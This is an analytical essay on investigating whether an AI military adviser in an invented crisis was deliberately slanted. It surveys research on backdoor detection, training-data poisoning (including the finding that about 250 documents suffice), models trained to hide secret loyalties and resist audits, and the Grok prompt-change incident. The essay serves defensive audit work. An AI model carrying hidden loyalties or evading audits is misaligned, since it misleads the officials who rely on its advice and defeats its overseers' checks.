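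The probes had to be trained on examples containing the trigger, so this method can test a suspected trigger but can't discover an unknown one. In the invented case, a probe's accuracy alone would also be weak evidence of an implant, because any competent model represents whether a question is about State B or State C. A probe could therefore separate the two sets of questions even in a model without an implant.

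Yu and colleagues' next step would be more informative because they interfered with the mechanism. They switched off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and the backdoor's success rate fell by about 90%. Adding a certain pattern to the model's internal state produced the payload on nearly all ordinary questions, while subtracting it suppressed the payload, in the best case to 0.39% of triggered questions. If State A's reviewers could create and remove the gap between the two countries in this way, they would have strong evidence of what inside the model causes it.

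Investigators can train some probes without knowing a backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples and detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, researchers had built those models for testing, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

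Keenan and colleagues avoid reading internal activity for this reason. They make many small changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a given answer. The losses on two answers that rely on the same machinery should rise and fall together. The score for an answer $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big)$$

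where $\ell_i(w)$ and $\ell_x(w)$ are the losses on trusted example $i$ and on the answer as the weights $w$ vary. A low score suggests that the model produced the answer in some unusual way.

One of their backdoors has no fixed trigger phrase and instead activates when a user's biography suggests they are a software engineer. The method detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, while four methods based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. This is promising for a review, since someone might design an implant to react to officials of State A. But the payload was again a single fixed sentence, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a shift in the balance of advice.

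Trusted examples are hard to find when the whole model is under suspicion, but the method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger. The method can also flag a question just because it is unusual. In tests on image models, it flagged pictures of a kind the model had not been trained on. If the reviewers in the invented case used only peacetime questions as trusted examples, the whole crisis might look anomalous, so they should include crises that involve State C and other countries. They would also have to accept some false alarms, because a threshold that flags 5% of normal answers would flag about 2 of the 40 assessments by chance.

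### Why a slant in opinion is harder to find than a phrase

Methods that search for a trigger work best when the trigger is a particular string of words. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compare such triggers with topic-based ones in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They suggest that a fixed phrase often draws a disproportionate share of the model's attention, and that making the model respond to it probably changes only the weights connected with that phrase. The signal from a topic may be spread across the whole question, and the model may need broader changes to respond to it.

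This was a hypothesis about removing backdoors, and the experiments only partly support it. Two defences weakened both kinds of backdoor in Llama-2, but they either greatly reduced the model's general ability or needed a lot of extra computing. The argument seems stronger for detection. A scanner can test a list of phrases one at a time, but an analyst can describe the same crisis in too many ways to list, and no single word has to stand out.

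The payload is also harder to recognise. Das and colleagues trained models to be negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and another model scored their answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.13, and the strongest attack averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers built the training examples. The average shift is clear, but a single critical answer could have come from either model, so reviewers looking for such a slant have to compare many answers.

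Positive slants had little effect, perhaps because the model was already quite positive. The most favourable score was 0.10. If this applies to other models, an implanter may find it easier to slant an adviser against State B than to slant it further towards State D.

### Audits of models with a known secret

Researchers can measure how well auditors work by hiding a behaviour in a model and having someone else look for it. In AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has been trained not to confess it. Some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The main tests used versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

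With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse, even though they need more access. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing.

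One of the more useful techniques for a military review is to have the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When it had the models write the user's side, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. If State A's adviser kept inventing users from one ministry, the reviewers would know whom to impersonate in their next test.

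The agent sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. Summaries of test conversations described one model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. A stronger investigator might do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model that has none.

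In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditor knew. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such conversations, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would benefit.

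| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |
| Both | 40–50%, with an automated auditor |

The first four rows are for five fixed questioning techniques, with 30 answers per technique and model. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, against 40% for the trained version. Those answers therefore could not show that anyone had trained the model to be loyal. Comparing politicians worked better. In a separate test of the middle-sized model, the five techniques detected loyalty to the right politician in 18% of answers and to each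 of four others in 4–8%. The replay with State C in place of State B uses the same kind of comparison.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition, but they expect this to be too expensive if the range is at all broad. Reviewers working after a crisis have fewer combinations to test. With five possible beneficiaries, ten conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, State A's reviewers would need a manageable 1,000 conversations. They also have the 40 questions that produced the slant, whereas Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to write their own.

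These audits were all black-box, and Lamerton and Roger think white-box methods might succeed where theirs failed. They also found that the loyalty took far more training than a simple backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. Someone who wants a flexible implant may therefore leave more training data for reviewers to find.

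### What positive and negative results prove

If one of these methods finds a trigger, and replays confirm that it switches the slant on and off, the reviewers have shown that the model contains a conditional mechanism. This is a large part of establishing cause, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the mechanism to be there.

Models contain a vast number of harmless mechanisms that work much like backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". The article concludes that a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, and that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. The second claim seems too strong for backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, given the results of Microsoft's scanner. Reviewers of a crisis also have a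 rough idea of the objective, because they know which way the advice leaned.

Triggers for harmful behaviour can also arise by accident, as in the model that misbehaved when asked about the sea. Microsoft says that "benign failures" in developing a model could produce behaviour like a backdoor's. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model trained with an instruction about ducks produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time when given that instruction, and 23.8% of the time when given "it quacks like a duck" instead. The paper treats this tolerance of rewording as a difference from classical backdoors, but researchers deliberately implanted the Harry Potter backdoor, which also depends on meaning.

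A negative result is even weaker evidence. The methods miss many implants, an attacker can test an implant against any published scanner, and some backdoors are provably undetectable even with full access to the weights.

In the invented case, assume that a scanner would catch 40% of implants like the suspected one and would raise a false alarm on 5% of models without an implant. It finds nothing. This would happen in 60% of cases with an implant and 95% of cases without one, so the likelihood ratio is

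$$\frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.63$$

The odds of an implant fall by a little over a third. If the reviewers had initially put the probability of an implant at 50%, they should now put it at about 39%. If the scanner caught 88% of such implants, the ratio would be about 0.13 and the probability about 11%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the scanner's detection rate, which nobody has measured for implants of this kind.

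A second scanner would multiply the odds by 0.63 again only if it tended to miss different implants from the first. If both search for fixed phrases, both would probably miss a trigger that depends on the topic.

An alarm would have been stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8. But the 5% in the invented case is an average over models without an implant, most of which have no conditional slant. The reviewers' main alternative explanation is that the model acquired such a slant by accident, and a scanner may flag models like that much more often. If it flagged 20% of them, an alarm would favour an implant over an accident by a factor of only 2.

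## Tracing the slant to training data and to people

In the invented case, State A's adviser seems to react to State B itself, and a scan of the weights found no trigger. The reviewers can still find out when the slant entered the model by running the same test on every saved version.

### Finding the stage

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict text using a huge collection of writing, much of it from web pages. The developer then trains the model on example conversations, and often on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Many developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A contractor may fine-tune the finished model, and the customer then adds hidden instructions and documents. If reviewers ask each version the same questions about State B and State C, they can see at which stage the gap between the two first appears.

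| Where the gap first appears | Likely source | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually during pretraining | A lean in much of the text | The developer's list of data sources |
| Suddenly during pretraining | A particular batch of data, possibly an earlier one | The order in which the model saw the data |
| In the developer's later training | Example conversations, or the grading of answers | Instructions to the people or models that wrote and graded them |
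| In the contractor's fine-tuning | The contractor's examples | The examples, and who supplied them |
| Only in the deployed system | Hidden instructions, retrieved documents or the servers | The ministry's own change logs |

In the invented case, the gap is 22 points in the base model and 23 after fine-tuning. This largely clears the contractor and suggests that the slant came from the developer in State D or from the data it used.

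The comparison works only if the reviewers got their copy of the base model from someone other than the contractor. They should also run both models at least once without the ministry's instructions and documents, because two models given the same slanted documents could show the same gap whatever their weights. What follows assumes that the gap remains under these conditions.

The one-point difference has a conservative standard error of about 11.6 points, so the contractor could have added ten points without it being detectable from these totals. Comparing the models prompt by prompt is more informative, because if the same prompts produce the gap in both models, the gap probably has a single origin.

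The escalation rates matter as well as the gap between them. Suppose the base model had recommended escalation in 40% of replays against State B and 18% against State C. The contractor's training would then have made the adviser far more aggressive towards both countries (68% and 45%) while hardly changing the gap. The test also doesn't show why the contractor picked this base model. A contractor that knew about the slant and wanted it would pass, and only its messages could reveal that intent.

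### Checking the fine-tuning job

The contractor's training could also have added a hidden behaviour unrelated to State B. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent can tell malicious fine-tuning jobs from benign ones. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, test it with harmful requests and write code. It then scored the job's danger from 0 to 10.

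The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five benign jobs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the benign audits, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious ones. That 1% is one audit out of 100, covering only five jobs, so the false-alarm rate on other jobs could be much higher. The agent often gave benign jobs high scores, sometimes with reason. After one job taught a model Kashmiri, the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. In a version with fewer tools, a second agent reviewed ten audits before giving a verdict. This caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

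Taken at face value, a clean result at the 1% threshold is about 0.44 times as likely from a malicious job as from a benign one (a likelihood ratio of 0.438/0.99), which would somewhat reduce the suspicion against State A's contractor. But the attacks mostly made models comply with harmful requests, and a slant in military advice may be harder to spot. Like Khilar's method, the agent looks only for what fine-tuning changed, so it would miss a slant already in the base model.

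The agent also can't tell a saboteur from a careless customer. One of the eight malicious jobs used Betley and colleagues' insecure code, which a firm could upload without knowing its effect. The agent judges what the training does to the model, so it would give both the same score. It did worst on number sequences written by a misaligned model, which carry the misalignment invisibly.

### From an answer back to the examples

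Once reviewers know the stage, they can try training-data attribution to find the examples responsible. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and see what changes, but this takes far too much computation. Most methods therefore estimate each example's effect from the model's internal activity or from how the example would change the weights.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use internal activity. They take a question that produced a bad answer and record the model's internal state at the last token of the question, which summarises what the model has read. They then calculate a gradient at the first token of the answer, meaning the direction in which the internal state would have to change to make that answer more likely. Joined together, these two lists of numbers form a signature, $h$. After computing a signature for every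 training example as well, they rank the examples by similarity:

$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(h(z_{\text{train}}),\, h(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

The score is 1 if the two signatures point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A further step shows which words in a high-ranking example matter most.

In one test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a backdoor. The trigger was the prefix "TY", which changed the sentiment of the answer. Of the 250 examples that the method ranked highest, more than 99% were poisoned. The best of six rival methods reached less than 8%, and picking at random would give 5%. The researchers also taught the models false facts, such as that silver's chemical symbol is Na. In those tests, between 88% and 98% of the method's top 100 examples were planted ones, depending on the model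 and the false fact.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure code to training files without looking inside the model. Its tool, CodeTracer, has a language model describe the unsafe behaviour, ignoring variable names and formatting. A search then retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each does the same unsafe thing. The researchers usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and it still worked with 8 million clean ones.

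In one of these tests it also flagged 40 clean files, a tiny share of 80,000. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two in three of the flagged files were clean. If reviewers treated the author of every flagged file as a suspect, most of their suspects would be innocent.

CodeTracer finds training files that resemble the bad output, assuming that a backdoor caused it and that the base model was clean. In the invented case, a similar search would turn up thousands of honest articles that describe State B as aggressive, whether or not any of them caused the slant. Someone could also fabricate a bad output to incriminate whoever wrote the matching files, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest having a person screen the reports. In a dispute between states, reviewers should accept only outputs they can reproduce.

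### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

In both of these studies, the researchers had planted the bad examples themselves and knew how many to look for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a harder and more realistic case. It concerns OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and training data. The model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor until it went through preference training, which used pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Afterwards it often complied, but only if the request included an instruction about the answer's form, such as a limit of 50 words. This looks rather like a backdoor with a trigger, but it emerged from ordinary training.

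The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two checkpoints differed. For each one, they subtracted the internal activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a single pattern. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely these differences matched the pattern.

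They then retrained the model to check whether the pairs were responsible. Removing the top 30,000 reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the accepted and rejected labels on them reduced it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. These experiments provide much better evidence of cause than a ranking. They also show that an accidental cause can be spread widely through the training data, since more than a third of the behaviour remained even without the worst 8% of the pairs.

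In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused it. Goodfire thinks these pairs were systematically mislabelled, perhaps because the grading favoured answers that followed instructions. A reviewer who found thousands of such pairs in a military adviser's training set might well suspect sabotage, and would need to know how the labels were produced to tell sabotage from bad grading.

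### When there are trillions of words, or no data at all

In the invented case, the reviewers have to search the base model's pretraining data, which may run to trillions of words. Li and colleagues' method took about five hours to trace 5,000 examples through a model with 70 billion parameters. At that speed, a billion documents would take about 113 years on the same hardware, or six weeks on a thousand copies of it. The search would probably take even more time, since web pages tend to be longer than fine-tuning examples. The method also relies on the boundary between a question and its answer, which plain text lacks.

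A filter can make the search practical, as in CodeTracer. But if the slant comes from a slightly hostile tone in a million news reports, no small group of documents caused it. The ranking will still put some documents at the top, and reviewers may mistake them for the cause. They can test this by removing the top documents and retraining from an earlier checkpoint. If the gap hardly changes, the cause lies elsewhere or is too spread out to trace to particular documents.

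Many developers withhold their training data for commercial or legal reasons, so a refusal by State D's developer would be only weak evidence of guilt. Because the developer is a suspect, a neutral body should run the searches, on the developer's premises if necessary, and publish only the results. It would need a way to check that the data are complete and are what the developer used in training.

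If the developer provides a checkpoint but no data, the reviewers can train the checkpoint on documents they suspect and see whether the slant appears. If it does, this would show that those documents can cause the slant, but not that the developer's data contained them.

### What 250 documents can do

A planted cause may be far too small to show up in a sample of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise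 behaved normally.

Poisoning the largest model still took only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training data, even though it trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

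So a reviewer can't dismiss a suspicious group of documents because it is a tiny share of the training data. Random sampling won't help much, because if 250 poisoned documents sit among a billion, a sample of a million has a 78% chance of containing none of them. A reviewer who knows the trigger phrase can search for it, but a slant against State B may have no such phrase.

Reviewers searching by checkpoint would also miss earlier poisoned documents if they searched only the data from just before the slant appeared. Anthropic's charts show that when 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data, the two largest models behaved normally for the first half of training, and the backdoor appeared only after they had seen more than 100 of the documents.

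It is unclear how much of this applies to slanted advice. The researchers chose gibberish, an unusually simple payload, because they could measure it during pretraining. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further clean training slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish the claim by ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size".

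Two other results give a rough idea of how many training examples a slant might need. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words as negative. The secret loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study took about 60,000 examples. A general hostility to State B is probably closer to the first case, and loyalty to State D to the second.

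If a few hundred documents are enough to cause the slant, more people could be responsible, because one person could write that many and put them on the web without the developer's knowledge. Finding them in State D's data would therefore be evidence that somebody planted the slant deliberately, but not necessarily the developer or State D.

### Propaganda with a disputed effect

The Pravda network is a real case of someone flooding the web with slanted text. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*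 (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that Pravda was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had suggested that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, several times from two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), four of which used them to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as false.

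All 34 references to Pravda were in answers to narrow questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They argue that if grooming had worked, the references should have appeared across all kinds of questions. But they asked only three broad questions, and an attacker would presumably succeed first where there is the least competition. They think a campaign designed to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. They concede, however, that they can't rule out deliberate exploitation of voids.

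Other sources are divided. A comment from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) supports the study and adds a small test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, has since repeated its figure of about one answer in three. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, attributes some chatbot errors to unintended exposure and others to deliberate attempts at corruption. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. If so, the two explanations describe the same event, and "data void" explains only why the attempt succeeded.

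The content is clearly propaganda. The claim that its publishers meant to reach chatbots is an inference, and how far they succeeded is disputed. A reviewer would need separate evidence on each point. Alyukov and colleagues warn that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, so even a boast by the publishers would not prove that the documents had any effect.

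The study is reassuring for ordinary users, who seldom ask about subjects that only Pravda covers. It is less reassuring for a ministry, whose questions in a crisis may concern an obscure port or a single ship. The chatbots in the study could also search the web, so it mostly measured what they retrieve and provides little evidence of what is in their weights. Reviewers can separate the two by asking the same questions with search switched off.

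### The unauthorised change to Grok

A slant that comes from one line of hidden instructions is much easier to trace. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The next day, according to Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions of Grok's reply bot, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change had bypassed the company's normal code review.

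A time-stamped record of changes apparently settled the cause in about a day. The explanation is credible because the behaviour began suddenly and appeared in unrelated conversations, as it would with such an instruction. The instruction is also some evidence of intent, since nobody is likely to write one about a single political claim by accident. By contrast, when Grok looked up Musk's opinions two months later, nothing in its hidden instructions explained the behaviour.

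But outsiders had to take the company's word for almost all of this. xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. It also did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok's replies included the claim that it had been instructed to accept the narrative as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is unreliable. Outsiders were least able to check the claim that the change was "unauthorized," which matters most for a finding of intent because it places the blame on an individual rather than on management.

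The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, three months earlier. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock, according to Gonzales of eWeek. Publication lets outsiders compare versions from then on, if the published text is what the bot receives, but it does not help them establish who changed the instructions in May.

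In the invented case, the slant is in the base model, so the closest equivalent to xAI's log would be the developer's record of the training data, if it survives. It might show that an employee in State D added a collection of documents about State B one evening without the usual approval. The reviewers would then have a person to question, but they would still need to show that those documents cause the gap. The employee may also have an innocent explanation, such as working late to meet a deadline.

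## Weighing the explanations against each other

The reviewers in the invented case have several results but no confession of sabotage. The slant follows State B's name, a scan of the weights found nothing, and the gap between State B and State C nearly disappears when the reviewers call the crisis an exercise. These results each fit more than one explanation, so someone who suspected either sabotage or the training data from the start could use them as support.

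### Evidence that separates the explanations

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for this kind of problem called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. Heuer (1999) sets out its eight steps in a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

Analysts begin by listing every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group whose members think differently, and put off judging them until the list is complete. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along the rows, asking how well each piece of evidence fits every explanation. They remove any evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and reword the explanations if necessary. After that, they work down the columns and try to reject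 explanations. Before reporting, they check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or faked. They report how likely each explanation is and name future observations that would change their minds.

Heuer thought that most analysts do roughly the opposite. They pick a favourite explanation and find plenty of support for it, without noticing that most of this support fits the rival explanations too. He compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The 70% escalation rate in the invented case is similar. However alarming it looks, it fits an implant, biased data and sycophancy about equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

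Heuer also distinguishes unproven explanations from disproved ones. Deception is often unproven because a competent deceiver hides the signs. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thought the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any signs if India was hiding its preparations. Before reporting no evidence of an implant, a reviewer should likewise ask whether the scan could be expected to detect a hidden one.

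Heuer sensibly lets analysts drop a suspicion of deception once a systematic search has found nothing. This advice can still go badly wrong, because a determined believer in the deception can always reply that the search was not good enough. Heuer had seen this kind of argument firsthand.

### Five ways to judge a defector

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, soon after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had not recruited Oswald. Some CIA officers believed the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them. The agency confined him for more than three years before accepting him as genuine, and former officers kept arguing about the case for decades. According to the CIA's obituary, *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, by 1975 Heuer feared his position in the affair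 would block his promotion in operations.

In "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment", a 1987 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Heuer compared five approaches people had taken to the question and concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

The KGB's possible motives couldn't show whether Nosenko was a plant or a real defector, because it would have had them either way. It could have wanted to clear itself over Oswald, to protect a spy inside the CIA, or to discredit Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier defector who had warned that false ones would follow him. Motive is no more useful for judging AI advisers, since a hostile state nearly always has a motive to slant its rival's advice.

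Another approach looks for anomalies. Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow, which his doubters took as signs of KGB control. But a genuine defector might tell the same lies to seem worth accepting. Anomalies are also hard to spot without knowing what is normal, and outsiders knew little about normal life in the KGB. A model has no biography to check, although its version history and training records may contain contradictions. Reviewers can at least learn what is normal for a model by testing others that haven't been tampered with. RAVEN's results on ordinary models showed that anomalies are common.

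The litmus test compares a doubtful source with a trusted one. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, trusted Golitsyn, and those who shared his view treated Nosenko's disagreements with Golitsyn as evidence against Nosenko. They also suspected sources who supported Nosenko. If Golitsyn was wrong, the judgements that relied on him were unsound. Reviewers use the same test when they compare an AI adviser with a supposedly clean model. In the invented case, anyone who trusted the base model would have found nearly the same gap in both models and declared the adviser normal.

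One test is to ask what the deceiver would have had to give up. Nosenko revealed real secrets, including the existence of microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, which seems a lot to sacrifice to plant one man. His doubters answered that the KGB had already lost those secrets, or would give up almost anything to protect a spy in the CIA. Neither side knew how much the secrets mattered to the KGB. The test is even weaker for a model, because an implanter gives up nothing by letting it provide sound advice for months, and the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would not cost much to produce.

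The last approach is to predict what should happen if the source is a plant, and check whether it does. Interrogators might expect a plant to confess under pressure, or later defectors to expose him. Nosenko never confessed, but people convinced he was a plant could attribute that to training. A prediction does little to resolve the dispute unless both sides agree beforehand on what would count against them, and with a human source it may take decades to find out whether the prediction was right.

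This approach transfers best to AI. Reviewers can ask fresh copies of a model the same question hundreds of times, changing one word, without fatigue or memory of earlier sessions affecting the answers. Nosenko's interrogators could not have asked him to retell his story with the assassination removed. A model may still recognise a test, so its answers can mislead too, but reviewers can make and check a new prediction in an afternoon.

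### The calculation

Heuer's table does not require analysts to consider base rates, meaning how often each explanation is true in general. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined an experiment that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not, and those who used it were less likely to take account of base rates. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) adds that people weighing three or more explanations may give them probabilities that add up to more than one, and the method has no check for this. It also cites Whitesmith's finding that the method did not reduce analysts' bias towards what they already believed.

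Bayes' rule includes base rates explicitly. For two explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and some evidence $E$, it is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how the two explanations compared before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying them gives the odds after the evidence.

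In the invented case, suppose the reviewers start with a 5% probability that an implant caused the slant and a 45% probability that biased data did. They judge that a slant would follow State B's name in 80% of cases of implant and 60% of cases of biased data. A clean scan would happen in 60% and 95% of cases, and a slant that fades in exercises in 50% and 10%. The odds of an implant against biased data are then

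$$\frac{0.05}{0.45} \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} \times \frac{0.6}{0.95} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.47$$

Biased data therefore remain about twice as likely as an implant, but before the tests they were nine times as likely.

To compare the five explanations, the reviewers multiply each prior by the three likelihoods in its row, then divide each product by the sum of all five so that the results add up to 100%. All the figures in the table are invented.

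| Explanation | Prior | Follows State B's name | Clean scan | Fades in exercises | Result | Result if the implant prior is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | 5% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% | 60% |
| Biased data | 45% | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 51% | 27% |
| Emergent misalignment | 15% | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 22% | 12% |
| Sycophancy | 20% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| Ordinary error | 15% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

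With the 5% prior, a reviewer who only looked for evidence against each explanation would probably rank the implant first. None of the three results would be surprising if there was an implant, whereas the fading in exercises would have only a one-in-ten chance if the data were biased. Bayes' rule still ranks biased data first because that explanation had a much higher prior probability. Heuer's method allows general assumptions as evidence, so a careful analyst could add a row for the rarity of sabotage, but the experiment suggests that analysts using the method may neglect this.

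The probability of an implant also depends heavily on the exercise test. It is only 7% after the name test and the scan, but rises to 24% because the slant faded in exercises. This is the least secure of the three results, since the gap could have shrunk by chance. If slants from biased data faded in exercises in 20% of cases instead of 10%, the probability of an implant would fall to 16%. The reviewers should therefore repeat the exercise test with new prompts before they spend money on another scanner.

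Other entries in the table are also debatable. It gives sycophancy only a 5% chance of producing a slant that follows State B's name, but an adviser might guess that officials in State A want to hear the worst about State B in particular. Raising that figure to 30% would increase the probability of sycophancy from 2% to 10% and hardly change the probability of an implant. The table also leaves out the gap in the base model. An implant by the developer and biased pretraining data would both predict that gap, so it does little to distinguish them. But it counts against emergent misalignment caused by the contractor's fine-tuning, so 22% is probably too high for that explanation.

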